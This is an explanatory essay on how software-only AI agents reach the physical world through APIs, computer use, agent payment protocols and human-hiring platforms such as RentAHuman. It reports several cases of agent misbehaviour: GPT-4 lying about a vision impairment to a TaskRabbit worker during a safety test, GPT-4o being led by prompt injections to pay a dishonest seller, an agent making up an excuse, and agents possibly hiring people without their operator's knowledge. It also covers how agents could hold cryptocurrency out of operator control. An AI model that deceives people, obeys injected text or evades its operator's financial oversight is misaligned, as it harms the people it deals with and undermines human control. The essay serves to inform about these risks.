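# How internet-connected software lets an AI system act on the physical and commercial world without robots

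## How can software without a body change things outside the computer?

An AI system that runs only on servers has no body, but it can still have physical effects because many people, businesses and devices act on the messages they receive. Shops ship goods when an order arrives, couriers collect parcels, people answer telephones, and some thermostats and door locks respond to commands sent over the internet. Software can trigger these actions if it can send the right message from an account the recipient accepts.

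Software could change things outside the computer before modern AI. A short script can reorder printer ink, for example. Large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can handle a wider range of tasks. One model can read an unfamiliar website, work out what the form requires and fill it in, even though no programmer wrote instructions for that site.

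### From text to action

On its own, a language model only produces text. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, wrote that the model usually suggests a list of steps and the user becomes "its hands", opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take such steps itself in pursuit of a task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the loop as perceiving, reasoning, acting and observing the consequences until the agent reaches its goal or exhausts its budget. The agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and gives it its task, accounts and money.

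Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 products. To be included, a system had to work with little supervision, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, handle vague instructions, and make substantial changes to its environment, a requirement that excludes ordinary chatbots.

An AI model changes things outside the computer through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and the values to use with it, in a format a program can read. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own." The surrounding software reads the request, carries out the operation and puts the result into the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the model writes a plain answer instead of another tool call. The model receives a description of each tool and the results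 of its calls, but never the program behind the tool. Somebody can therefore install a check in the software between the model and the world, and the model's information about what happened is limited to what that software returns.

Many tools pass the request on to another company through an API (application programming interface), a documented set of requests that lets one program use another program's service. A courier's API might take two addresses and a parcel weight, and return a price and a tracking number. Developers used to have to write separate code to connect an agent to each service. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for how services describe their tools to AI agents and accept calls from them. A service that follows the standard can send an agent's software a list of its tools, with a name, a plain-language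 description and the required inputs for each. The software shows this list to the model, which can then call any tool on it.

Several features of the Model Context Protocol matter for errands in the physical world. A service can answer a call by asking for a missing detail or the user's confirmation, and the software then repeats the call with the answer attached. The service can also return errors in a form the model can use, such as a note that a date is in the wrong format, and results that include images and sound as well as text. The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but each maker of agent software decides whether to follow this. The standard is widely used. Its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and Staufer and colleagues found support for it in 20 of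 the 30 agents they studied.

### Services that have no API

Many businesses have a website but no interface designed for programs. An AI agent can deal with them through "computer use", which means operating an ordinary screen, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes a version in which the model receives a screenshot and replies with an action, such as a left click at given pixel coordinates or text to type. The operator's software performs the action on a desktop, takes another screenshot and sends it back. The toolset has 17 actions, including scrolling, dragging and zooming in on small print. A companion tool for web browsers also gives the model the page's underlying structure, so it can select a named field instead of specifying a point on the screen.

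Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* quotes a customer that runs agents inside healthcare and insurance systems with no API. With the updated tool, the customer's longest claims procedure fell from 32 minutes to 13. Companies tend to feature their most satisfied customers in launch announcements, so this result may not be typical, but it does show that computer use can give agents access to old, closed systems designed for a clerk to operate.

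AI agents have quickly become more reliable at using computers, but they are still much less reliable on long tasks. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday desktop work on which people completed 72.4%. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a later version of the test. The original OSWorld tasks take a person only about two minutes, so the XLANG Lab and its collaborators built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) from 108 longer workflows, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. The same model fully completed only 20.6% of them. The agents could click and type well enough, but they lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work.

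Newer models do better. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% full completion, but its modified tasks and grading prevent a direct comparison. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on a subset of tasks that works offline, taking roughly 40 minutes a task. The 72.6% score includes partial credit, which overstates how well an agent handles physical errands. An agent that ordered the right item to the wrong address would earn many of the points even though the errand failed.

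### One errand, step by step

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a bakery in another city has posted its holiday hours, and the bakery does not answer its phone. The agent can use a hypothetical but ordinary service that sends people to take photographs.

1. The operator types the question. (Digital.)
2. The model writes a tool call that names the photography service and gives the bakery's address, a short instruction ("photograph the notice in the window so that the text is readable") and a price limit. (Digital.)
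3. The operator's software checks the call against whatever rules the operator has set, perhaps pauses for approval, and sends it to the service. (Digital.)
4. The service checks the account and the payment. It either accepts the job and returns an order number, or returns an error that the model can correct, such as an incomplete address. (Digital.)
5. The service offers the job to people nearby, and one of them accepts. (The offer travels digitally; the decision happens in a person's head.)
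6. That person walks to the bakery, stands in front of the window and points a phone at it. (Physical.)
7. The phone's camera turns light into an image file and uploads it. (Physical to digital.)
8. The service returns the photograph, and the operator's software places it in the model's input. (Digital.)
9. The model reads the notice and answers the operator. If glare hides the text, it writes a new tool call asking for a second photograph from an angle. (Digital.)

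The walk takes far longer than the other steps, so the agent's software has to handle the wait. MCP has an optional extension that lets the software check at intervals whether a long job has finished. If the photography service had only a website, the agent could place the same order by computer use, and the person doing the walk would notice no difference.

Almost all of the errand is bookkeeping. The one fully physical step is done by an intermediary, meaning the person, firm or machine that performs the physical step an agent has asked for. The intermediary replaces Granados's user, who did the physical work for the model. The tool call would have been the same text if no service had existed to receive it. It has an effect because of the account, the money, and a business willing to act on orders from strangers.

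The information that comes back to the model is less reliable than it looks. If the model receives a photograph of a bakery, it cannot tell from the image alone whether it shows the right bakery or was taken that day. Barath Raghavan and the security technologist Bruce Schneier described the general problem in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), an essay named after a fighter pilot's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A pilot's radar returns were constrained by physics, and faking them took stealth or jamming, whereas "text can claim anything, and images can show impossibilities." A notice in the bakery's window could even carry a prompt injection, which is text planted to make an agent that reads it follow someone else's instructions. Anthropic's documentation warns that instructions inside images can sometimes override the user's.

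### What a body provides

The physical-interface barrier is the limit on an AI system's influence that comes from having no body or robots of its own. Arguments about AI takeover turn partly on how high this barrier is, and the question is hard to discuss while "a body" remains one lump. A human body provides at least four separable things, and different channels supply them. (A channel is any route by which software obtains a physical or commercial effect, or an observation.)

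Software without a body can have things lifted, carried, assembled and repaired by using shops and couriers, hiring workers, or controlling machines already on a network. These provide a wide range of services, but the options are fixed. For example, a shop sells what is in its catalogue, and a networked valve opens and closes.

Some tasks require someone to be present at a particular place and time, such as waiting in a queue, attending a viewing or witnessing a handover, even though that person may not move anything. Mailed goods and most machines cannot do this, so the obvious option is to hire a person. A telephone call is a partial substitute, since the caller can question and persuade people in real time without being in the room.

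Software can observe a place without being there. Camera feeds, phone positions and ship locations are all telemetry, meaning measurements sent automatically from a distance, and some of it is public or for sale. Software may even have an advantage over a body, which can look at only one street at a time. But sensors cover only the places their owners chose, and the AI system has to trust that the data is accurate.

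People also use their bodies to deal with others as legally recognised persons who can open bank accounts, sign leases, and be sued. A robot body would not give an AI system that legal standing, so the system usually uses its operator's name and accounts instead.

A bank verifies its customer's legal identity, while many websites ask for very little identification. For 21 of the 30 agents they studied, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. Six agents used browser identifiers that make their traffic resemble a person's. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, so that a site could confirm where they came from.

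The bakery errand required presence, perception, almost no moving of objects, and the use of the operator's standing to pay. Other errands require these four things in different proportions, and an agent that can easily buy a ladder may have no way to get anyone to climb it.

### Schneier's world-sized robot

Schneier described these channels as a single machine in *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot*, an essay of February 2016. He divided networked devices into sensors, which he compared to eyes and ears, and actuators (the parts that do things), which he compared to hands and feet. Computing power, much of it in the cloud, connected the two. A robot is classically defined as something that senses, thinks and acts, so he concluded, "We're building a world-sized robot, and we don't even realize it." In *AI Needs to Be Both Trusted and Trustworthy*, published by Wired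 in January 2024, he described language models as doing the thinking and predicted that people would start connecting them to sensors and actuators through APIs that year.

Schneier's comparison to a robot is useful but seriously limited, because the limbs of his robot don't always move on command as a real robot's arm would. They belong to thousands of separate owners, who can charge for them, switch them off or refuse to let them be used. Schneier acknowledged this in 2016, writing that the robot would have no single mind and that corporations and governments would control large parts of it.

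His 2024 timing was good, since MCP appeared that year. He expected the connections to start small, with models summarising email and writing limited replies, arguing with customer service over chat for refunds, and making travel reservations. Most of this has happened. OpenAI now promotes GPT-6 Astra for filling in online forms, organising calendars and drafting summaries in email, and seven of the 30 agents in the Index advertised tasks such as forms, ordering and booking. Advertising shows that such products exist, but it is little evidence of how often they get a booking right. The prediction about refunds is harder to assess. A computer-use agent can certainly type into a support chat, which is a web page with a text box, but this doesn't show how well agents have done at getting refunds.

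Schneier also described thermostats that predict where people will go next in a house, appliances that negotiate with the power company, and fleets of cars piloted from the cloud. The main advertised uses in the Index were research, office workflows and operating websites, none of which resembles his examples. This is only weak evidence against him, because the Index excluded single-purpose systems such as a dedicated heating controller. Still, general-purpose agents seem to have started operating websites well before household equipment such as boilers. The likely reason, which Schneier himself gave, is that language models are especially good at working with systems designed for humans.

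One sketch of future industry describes AI systems that order supplies, manage their own finances and call on humans for jobs too specialised for robots. AI agents can already hire people without running a factory, through marketplaces such as RentAHuman. Developers have been more cautious about giving agents control over money. OpenAI's agent of January 2025 declined banking transactions and was trained to ask the user before submitting an order. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent still needed the user's approval at checkout, while Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity, required no such approval and continued on its own once the user had started it.

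## What can an AI agent order, and how does it pay?

The photography service in the bakery errand was hypothetical, but many real businesses take orders from software. Companies that serve other businesses generally have APIs, because their customers wanted to automate orders long before AI agents existed. Companies that sell to individuals usually have a website, which an agent has to use as a shopper would.

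Printed letters are among the easiest physical things to order through software. An agent can send a document and an address through an API to Lob, a US company that prints the letter and hands it to the postal service. Businesses can order couriers in a similar way through Uber Direct and DoorDash Drive, whose APIs let them get a price, request a driver and track the delivery. Companies such as EasyPost offer much the same for ordinary parcels.

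Rides and meals are harder for a private person's agent to order. Uber has an API that lets approved organisations book trips for other people, and clinics use it to bring patients to appointments, but an individual's agent normally has to use the app or website. Meal delivery companies built their APIs mainly for restaurants. For groceries, Instacart had a working checkout inside ChatGPT by March 2026, and was the only company that did at the time, according to the trade blog Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026).

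Made-to-order manufacturing gives software the widest choice of objects, because the customer supplies the design. A customer can upload a 3D model to Xometry, whose software estimates a price from the shape and material before a machine shop makes the part. Circuit-board makers such as JLCPCB also work from uploaded files. An agent can write these files and usually orders through the maker's website, though some makers have APIs for regular customers. Engineers reject parts that their machines can't produce, and many firms refuse to make weapon parts. Many suppliers of synthetic DNA, which is also made to order, screen both the sequence and the customer.

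In September 2026, Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, began letting an agent in the buyer's browser fill in the checkout and place the order once the buyer confirms (Southern, 2026, *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*). It does this through WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets a web page offer its functions to a browser agent as tools, so the agent doesn't have to find the right button in a screenshot. By that month, the payments company Stripe was also using WebMCP to speed up agents' purchases (Mecozzi and Kaliski, 2026, *How Stripe is designing Checkout for AI agents*). Amazon, by contrast, stops agents from buying on its platform, and United Airlines announced in November that it would block them from booking tickets (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*).

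### One purchase, from request to refund

Suppose a user asks an agent for a kettle under $60, and the shop supports the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard that OpenAI and Stripe developed for orders and payments by agents. The agent picks a kettle, and the shop returns a total of $54, including delivery. Before any money moves, the user sees the item and the total on a screen and approves the purchase.

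OpenAI's software now asks the shop's payment provider for a token, a stand-in that the shop can charge without ever seeing the card number. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* sets out the request. It contains the card details and an "allowance" that limits what the token can do:

- It works only for one merchant and one checkout session.
- The shop can charge no more than a maximum amount in a given currency, here 54 US dollars.
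- It expires at a stated time.
- Its permitted use is "one_time", the only value the format accepts.

The request also includes risk signals, such as a score for how likely it is that someone is testing stolen cards. Each request has a unique key, so if the connection drops and OpenAI's software sends the request again, the provider can recognise the duplicate. The provider returns an error if the same key arrives with different details.

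According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, the provider returns the token to OpenAI, which passes it to the shop. The shop then charges the token to complete the payment. Before doing so, it can check its stock, run its usual fraud tests and refuse the sale. According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's website, businesses can accept or decline orders by agent, by transaction or by their own rules.

From here the purchase is ordinary. The shop packs the kettle and gives it to a carrier. The shop is also the "merchant of record", the seller legally responsible for the sale, so a user whose kettle arrives broken asks the shop for a refund. If the shop refuses, the user can dispute the charge with the bank. The shop and its payment provider, not OpenAI, handle refunds and disputed charges.

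These limits work well against theft, since a thief who copied the token could at worst pay that one shop $54 for that one order. They don't protect against a bad choice by the agent. If a misleading product page or a prompt injection steered the agent to a worse kettle at the same price, the payment would pass every check, and only the user's glance at the approval screen could stop it.

### Who authorised the payment?

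The ACP payment request has no field for the buyer's signature. OpenAI signs the request, and the payment provider has to trust OpenAI's assurance that a person approved the purchase. That assurance may be enough when the platform is a large company with a reputation to lose, but it is weak evidence if the buyer later denies placing the order.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) produces stronger evidence. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shop first signs an offer listing the items and prices. The agent then needs two signed "mandates". A Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy these items, and a Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for them. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, ties each mandate to the shop's offer, so any later change to a price can be detected. The user reviews and signs the mandates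 on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code instead of a language model, because *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker.

AP2 also covers purchases made while the user is away. Suppose someone wants two concert tickets for under $200 as soon as they go on sale. They sign an "open" mandate containing those constraints and the agent's public key, preferably with a short expiry time. When the tickets appear, the agent signs a "closed" mandate for the specific order and sends both mandates. The shop's code checks the signatures and that the order meets each constraint. The shop and payment processor then return signed receipts, which either side can produce in a dispute.

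This is an improvement, but it has two weaknesses. A verifier may rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of checking a credential that belongs to the user, which again means trusting a company. AP2 also forbids using one open mandate for several purchases, but it makes the shopping agent responsible for this, even though AP2's designers distrust the agent. A payment company that saw both requests could probably catch the reuse.

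The card networks have their own schemes. Visa's 2025 Trusted Agent Protocol has agents sign their web requests so that a shop can tell a recognised agent from an unknown bot. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to let users authorise and control what agents do. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets login standards, announced in April that it would develop common specifications from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. It says members from Visa and Mastercard chair the group working on payments.

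American Express, Mastercard and Visa also worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Wallet, which launched on November 13, 2026. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and confirms with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), businesses can accept the token with their existing systems, without first adopting a new protocol.

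x402 works without cards. It takes its name from a web status code, 402 or "Payment Required", that went almost unused for decades. Stablecoin Insider, a trade site, lists the steps. A program requests something from a server, which replies with code 402, a price and the currencies it accepts. The program signs a payment from its cryptocurrency wallet and repeats the request with the signature attached. The server verifies the payment and delivers. It can leave the verification and settlement to a "facilitator", which Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, offers as a service. Circle's version uses a signature format that fixes the sender, the recipient, the exact amount and a time window, along with a one-time number that prevents reuse. The protocol has no equivalent of a disputed card charge, so a buyer who receives nothing depends on the seller to send the money back.

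| Scheme | Who approves | What the record shows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACP | The user, on the agent platform's screen | The platform requested a payment limited to one shop, checkout, amount and time | Whether a person really approved it |
| AP2 | The user, or the agent within limits the user signed | The order matches a signed offer or signed limits | Whether the user understood what they signed |
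| ChatGPT Wallet | The user, with a security check each time | Someone who passed the check allowed this purchase | Whether the item is what the user wanted |
| x402 | Whoever controls the wallet's key | The key approved a transfer of this amount to this recipient | Who controls the key, and whether a person was involved |

### How much agents actually buy

The most prominent early service, OpenAI's Instant Checkout, failed within months. It was a buy button inside ChatGPT, built on ACP and launched in September 2025. It began with Etsy sellers, and Fortune (2025) reported that more than a million Shopify merchants would soon follow. In March 2026, Shopify's president told investors that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. OpenAI withdrew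 the feature that month and returned ChatGPT's focus to finding and comparing products, according to Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* (2026).

Few shops adopted the buy button, and Shopifreaks put its conversion rate at under 1%, compared with an industry average of 3–4%. ChatGPT Wallet is easier for shops to adopt because they can keep their existing payment systems. It is less clear that shoppers will use it, since they still have to approve each purchase. OpenAI started with US Pro subscribers, and warned that some websites may block agents by accident and that fraud systems may reject legitimate orders. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchasing entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time.

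Other signs point to growth from a low base. *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* (Jarboe, 2026) reported a fifteenfold rise in AI shopping orders on Shopify. It also covered tests by the software-testing company QAwerk, which found that checkouts, product data and refunds were not ready for agents. According to Eco, PayPal joined ACP as a payment provider in October 2025, and a new stable version of the protocol came out in April 2026, after Instant Checkout's buy button had gone. AP2 has many partners, but Lumar, which assesses how ready websites are for agents, had found no verified use in a third party's live service by late July 2026.

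x402 has the largest published transaction count. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange that created it, reported 165 million payments by April 2026, worth roughly $50 million in total, and 69,000 active agents, according to Spark's *x402*. That comes to about 30 cents a payment. At that size, most of the payments are probably for data and online services. They are good evidence that software can pay software, but not that agents are buying many physical goods.

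### Whose money does an agent spend?

When an agent pays by card, it spends its operator's money. A bank has verified the cardholder's identity, sends that person the bill and can cancel the card. An AI system has no legal identity, so it can only use an account that belongs to a person or a company. According to Constantin, some financial firms, including Schwab and JPMorgan, block agents even from accounts their customers own.

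An agent doesn't need an account to pay with cryptocurrency. A wallet is essentially a pair of cryptographic keys, which any program can generate in a fraction of a second without permission. Whoever has the private key can spend the money. Eco lists, as one of the attractions of x402, that an agent can pay for a service without an account or a monthly invoice.

An agent with its own wallet may not control the money in it. The operator usually runs the computer that stores the key, and can copy the key or move the funds. Some wallet services also let the operator set spending limits that the agent can't change. An agent would have its own money in practice only if it alone had access to the key. The law would still not recognise the agent as the owner, but that would do little to help an operator recover the funds.

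The operator usually funds the agent's wallet, but the agent might earn the money itself. According to Circle, any service that programs can reach over the web can act as a seller under x402, so an agent could in principle charge other programs for data or computing work without dealing with a bank. It could then spend the proceeds on other online services.

An AI agent with cryptocurrency generally still needs identified people to help it buy physical goods. Most shops and couriers don't accept cryptocurrency directly, and a parcel needs a delivery address where somebody will accept it. Converting cryptocurrency into a bank balance normally means using an exchange, and exchanges in the United States and the European Union must verify their customers' identities. Issuers of digital dollars such as USDC can freeze tokens at a specific blockchain address. Most blockchains also publish every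 transfer, so an investigator can often follow funds to an exchange that has the customer's name on record.

All of these checkpoints have gaps. Some exchanges ignore the rules, some gift card sellers take cryptocurrency, and a person with a verified account can convert money for an agent. An agent could also pay people directly for tasks if they accept cryptocurrency. Identity checks therefore make it harder for an AI system to use money without its operator's help, mainly because it must find a willing person or a careless business. They do much less to stop a human criminal who uses an agent and already has an account.

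### Do agents buy and sell well?

Payment protocols can show that an agent was allowed to buy something, but not that it chose sensibly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft to study these choices, in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent could search, exchange messages with sellers and pay for one of their proposals.

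The researchers scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

Fit was 1 if the order included every item and feature the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. The value was twice the average price of the requested items. If a meal typically costs $20, its value is $40, so an agent that buys the right meal for $18 scores 22, while an agent that pays $18 for a meal with one dish missing scores −18.

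When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to write their own searches. Even then, the leading commercial models beat a simple rule that bought from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored features such as parking.

More choice made the results worse. When the researchers raised the number of search results from three to 100, total customer utility fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. They also tended to accept the first proposal that arrived, choosing it 60–100% of the time. At the low end of that range, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. If real agents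 shopped this way, a business would gain more from replying quickly than from lowering its prices.

Some sellers in the simulation cheated by putting invented awards, fake reviews, alarming claims about competitors or prompt injections in their business descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but prompt injections often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the dishonest seller. Two small open models were also easy to manipulate. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may well do better, but the differences between them suggest that the operator's choice of model matters a great deal.

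In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded employees' real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, the company's messaging system, without consulting anyone. They listed over 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals at around 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other).

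Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, though only one led to real exchanges. In two, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, a substantial difference given the median price of $12. The same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

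The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Fairness ratings were almost identical. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by people who gave that instruction. The results suggest that people with weaker agents might not complain about worse deals, but they can't show how large the gap would be between a strong agent and a stranger's weak one, because this was a friendly market among colleagues, with small sums and no fraudsters.

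The agents' mistakes were more often odd than expensive. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had interviewed him for less than ten minutes and knew little about him. Another, while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with an employee's dog, apologised for a slow reply and blamed a house move it had made up. The two agents still agreed on a date, and the visit took place that day.

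## Can an AI agent hire people to do physical work?

Software could hire people through an API long before today's AI agents existed. Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, in late 2005. "Requesters" posted tasks by hand or from a program and set the fee, and approved workers completed them. More than 500,000 people signed up. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes relying on Mechanical Turk as a full-time job after an illness and says the work was typically underpaid.

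A program could send Mechanical Turk a photograph and get back a description without the programmer ever speaking to the person who wrote it. But most of the work happened on a screen. TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* lists image tagging, transcription and surveys among the tasks. By the time Amazon closed the marketplace on September 30, 2026, AI models could already do much of this work. But a model on a server still needs someone to go to a place and pick something up.

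### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case of an AI model hiring a person comes from a test of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation, to find out whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without help. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether they were talking to a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker sent the solution.

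ARC Evals later published the whole exchange in *The TaskRabbit example*, which shows that people helped the model much more than the system card's short summary suggests. The researchers told the model in its prompt to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no working browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described each page in text.

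The model wrote the job description, offered $20, chose a worker and answered questions in the chat. The worker opened the account about 15 minutes after first saying hello. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and planned to delegate it to a copy of itself. A researcher replaced that reasoning with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and the model then asked the worker again. The model came up with the lie about its eyesight itself, although the prompt had already hinted at concealment by including a false name. The model left a five-star review and a 10% tip. The CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model went to enter the last solution, and the researcher ended the test.

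An early version of GPT-4 could therefore brief a stranger, keep the conversation going and deceive them when they became suspicious. The test is weak evidence that it could act independently, and OpenAI reported that ARC had found it ineffective at replicating itself and acquiring resources. ARC Evals said the researchers had deliberately helped it past seemingly trivial obstacles to explore abilities just beyond the models of the time. Agents can now operate a browser themselves, so that part of the help matters less, but they still need an account and a payment card. The job also involved no physical work, since the worker did everything at a keyboard.

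### How RentAHuman works

RentAHuman invites AI agents to hire people, unlike TaskRabbit, which expects its customers to be human. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched the site in early February 2026, and it accepts human customers too. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) compares it to a bare-bones version of the freelance marketplaces Fiverr and Upwork. Workers create profiles with their skills, location and hourly rate. Dallas Innovates' *‘RentAHuman’ Platform Includes North Texans Who Can Be Rented by AI Agents* describes someone in Dallas who would photograph a building for $30 an hour.

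An agent can hire in two ways, as Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* explains. It can search the profiles by location and rate and message a suitable person, or it can post a "bounty", a public advertisement for a task. A bounty goes through these steps:

1. The requester states the task, the place, the price, the number of workers wanted and the proof they must send back.
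2. People apply, and the requester or its agent chooses among them.
3. The payment sits in escrow, which means that a third party holds it until the requester accepts the work.
4. The worker does the job and uploads the proof, such as a photograph.
5. The requester checks the proof and releases the money.

At launch, payment was in stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of an ordinary currency, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. Most early listings, however, gave prices in US dollars.

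People can do all this on the website, programs can use the API, and AI agents can use MCP. An agent could use the service for the bakery errand.

### Profiles and paid work

RentAHuman has had far more people looking for work than jobs to give them. It claimed 10,000 users within 48 hours. When it claimed 70,000, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles, according to Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*. The platform reported 539,000 workers within two weeks of launch and 776,000 by July, when JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) described it. The lawyer who wrote that article had signed up mostly out of curiosity, so a profile does not always belong to someone waiting for a job. In early December RentAHuman advertised just over 787,000 profiles. If the counts are comparable, the platform gained only about 11,000 sign-ups between July and December, compared with about half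 a million in its first two weeks.

There are far fewer jobs than profiles. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) reports that a search of RentAHuman and two rivals on May 31, 2026 returned 981 listings, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Of these, 779 advertised a real task, and the rest were promotions, offers of services or posts that asked nobody to do anything. Just over half of the 779 had already been cancelled, and nearly half showed no applications, despite the hundreds of thousands of profiles. One rival had a single listing and the other had none. When YeckehZaare checked again in August, the first had none and the second had four.

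Nobody outside the company knows how many jobs workers have completed. Public listings don't show who did the work or who got paid. Liteplo's profile at Y Combinator, an investor in startups, claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. Recurring revenue usually comes from subscriptions, so the figure is a poor guide to what workers earned.

Reporters who tried to earn money there in the early weeks did badly. Reece Rogers of WIRED earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He set his rate at $5 an hour and received no offers. He applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it, and heard nothing. An agent called Adi then offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also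 emailed him. For his last attempt, he took a taxi to collect Valentine's Day flyers to put up, but they weren't there, and the job turned out to be another advertising campaign for an AI company.

One reporter's two days on the platform, within its first two weeks, suggest a shortage of genuine customers. They are too little evidence for Wilkins's conclusion in Futurism that AI agents can't act as middlemen, let alone replace human bosses. Futurism found more activity a few weeks later, when holding a sign in public had become the usual job. Many of the signs said that an AI had hired their holders, so the work partly advertised the marketplace.

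Some people do get paid. *Hire a human*, an El País article (Pérez Colomé, 2026), describes someone who earned $70 by standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job." The customer was in fact Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist and doctoral student testing the platform. Another listing offered €9 to anyone who would walk slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and record a video. Someone did it, though the listing gave no reason for the task.

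### Are the customers really AI agents?

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, give the most detailed account of the platform's first weeks. On February 20 they downloaded all 303 publicly visible bounties, each of which had an identifier showing how it was posted. Of these, 204 came through the website, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The API and MCP bounties, which the researchers call "programmatic", totaled 99, or about a third.

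The researchers caution that a programmatic post may not come from an autonomous agent, since a person can use the API directly or approve every call that an MCP client makes. But software that operates a browser would look like a web user, so they treat a third as the minimum share of programmatic posts.

They also looked for signs of automation. The median gap between programmatic posts was four minutes, compared with about 34 minutes for posts made on the website. One MCP account posted 20 bounties, typically 28 seconds apart, under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". Many titles were near copies of one another, and some listings told workers to send their results to a web address that a program would read. These patterns suggest software, but not necessarily an AI agent, because a person with a short script could produce all of them. Scripts have been posting jobs since Mechanical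 Turk.

Some individual listings look more like the work of an AI. An account named "Cursor Agent", apparently connected to a code editor, advertised seven software and design jobs. If a coding assistant posted them on its own, it was subcontracting part of its task, perhaps without the developer's knowledge. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with exact dimensions and holes for a camera, and explained, "I need a body." Mehta and Deshkumar consider this consistent with an AI author, but a person might also have written it as a joke, given the site's premise.

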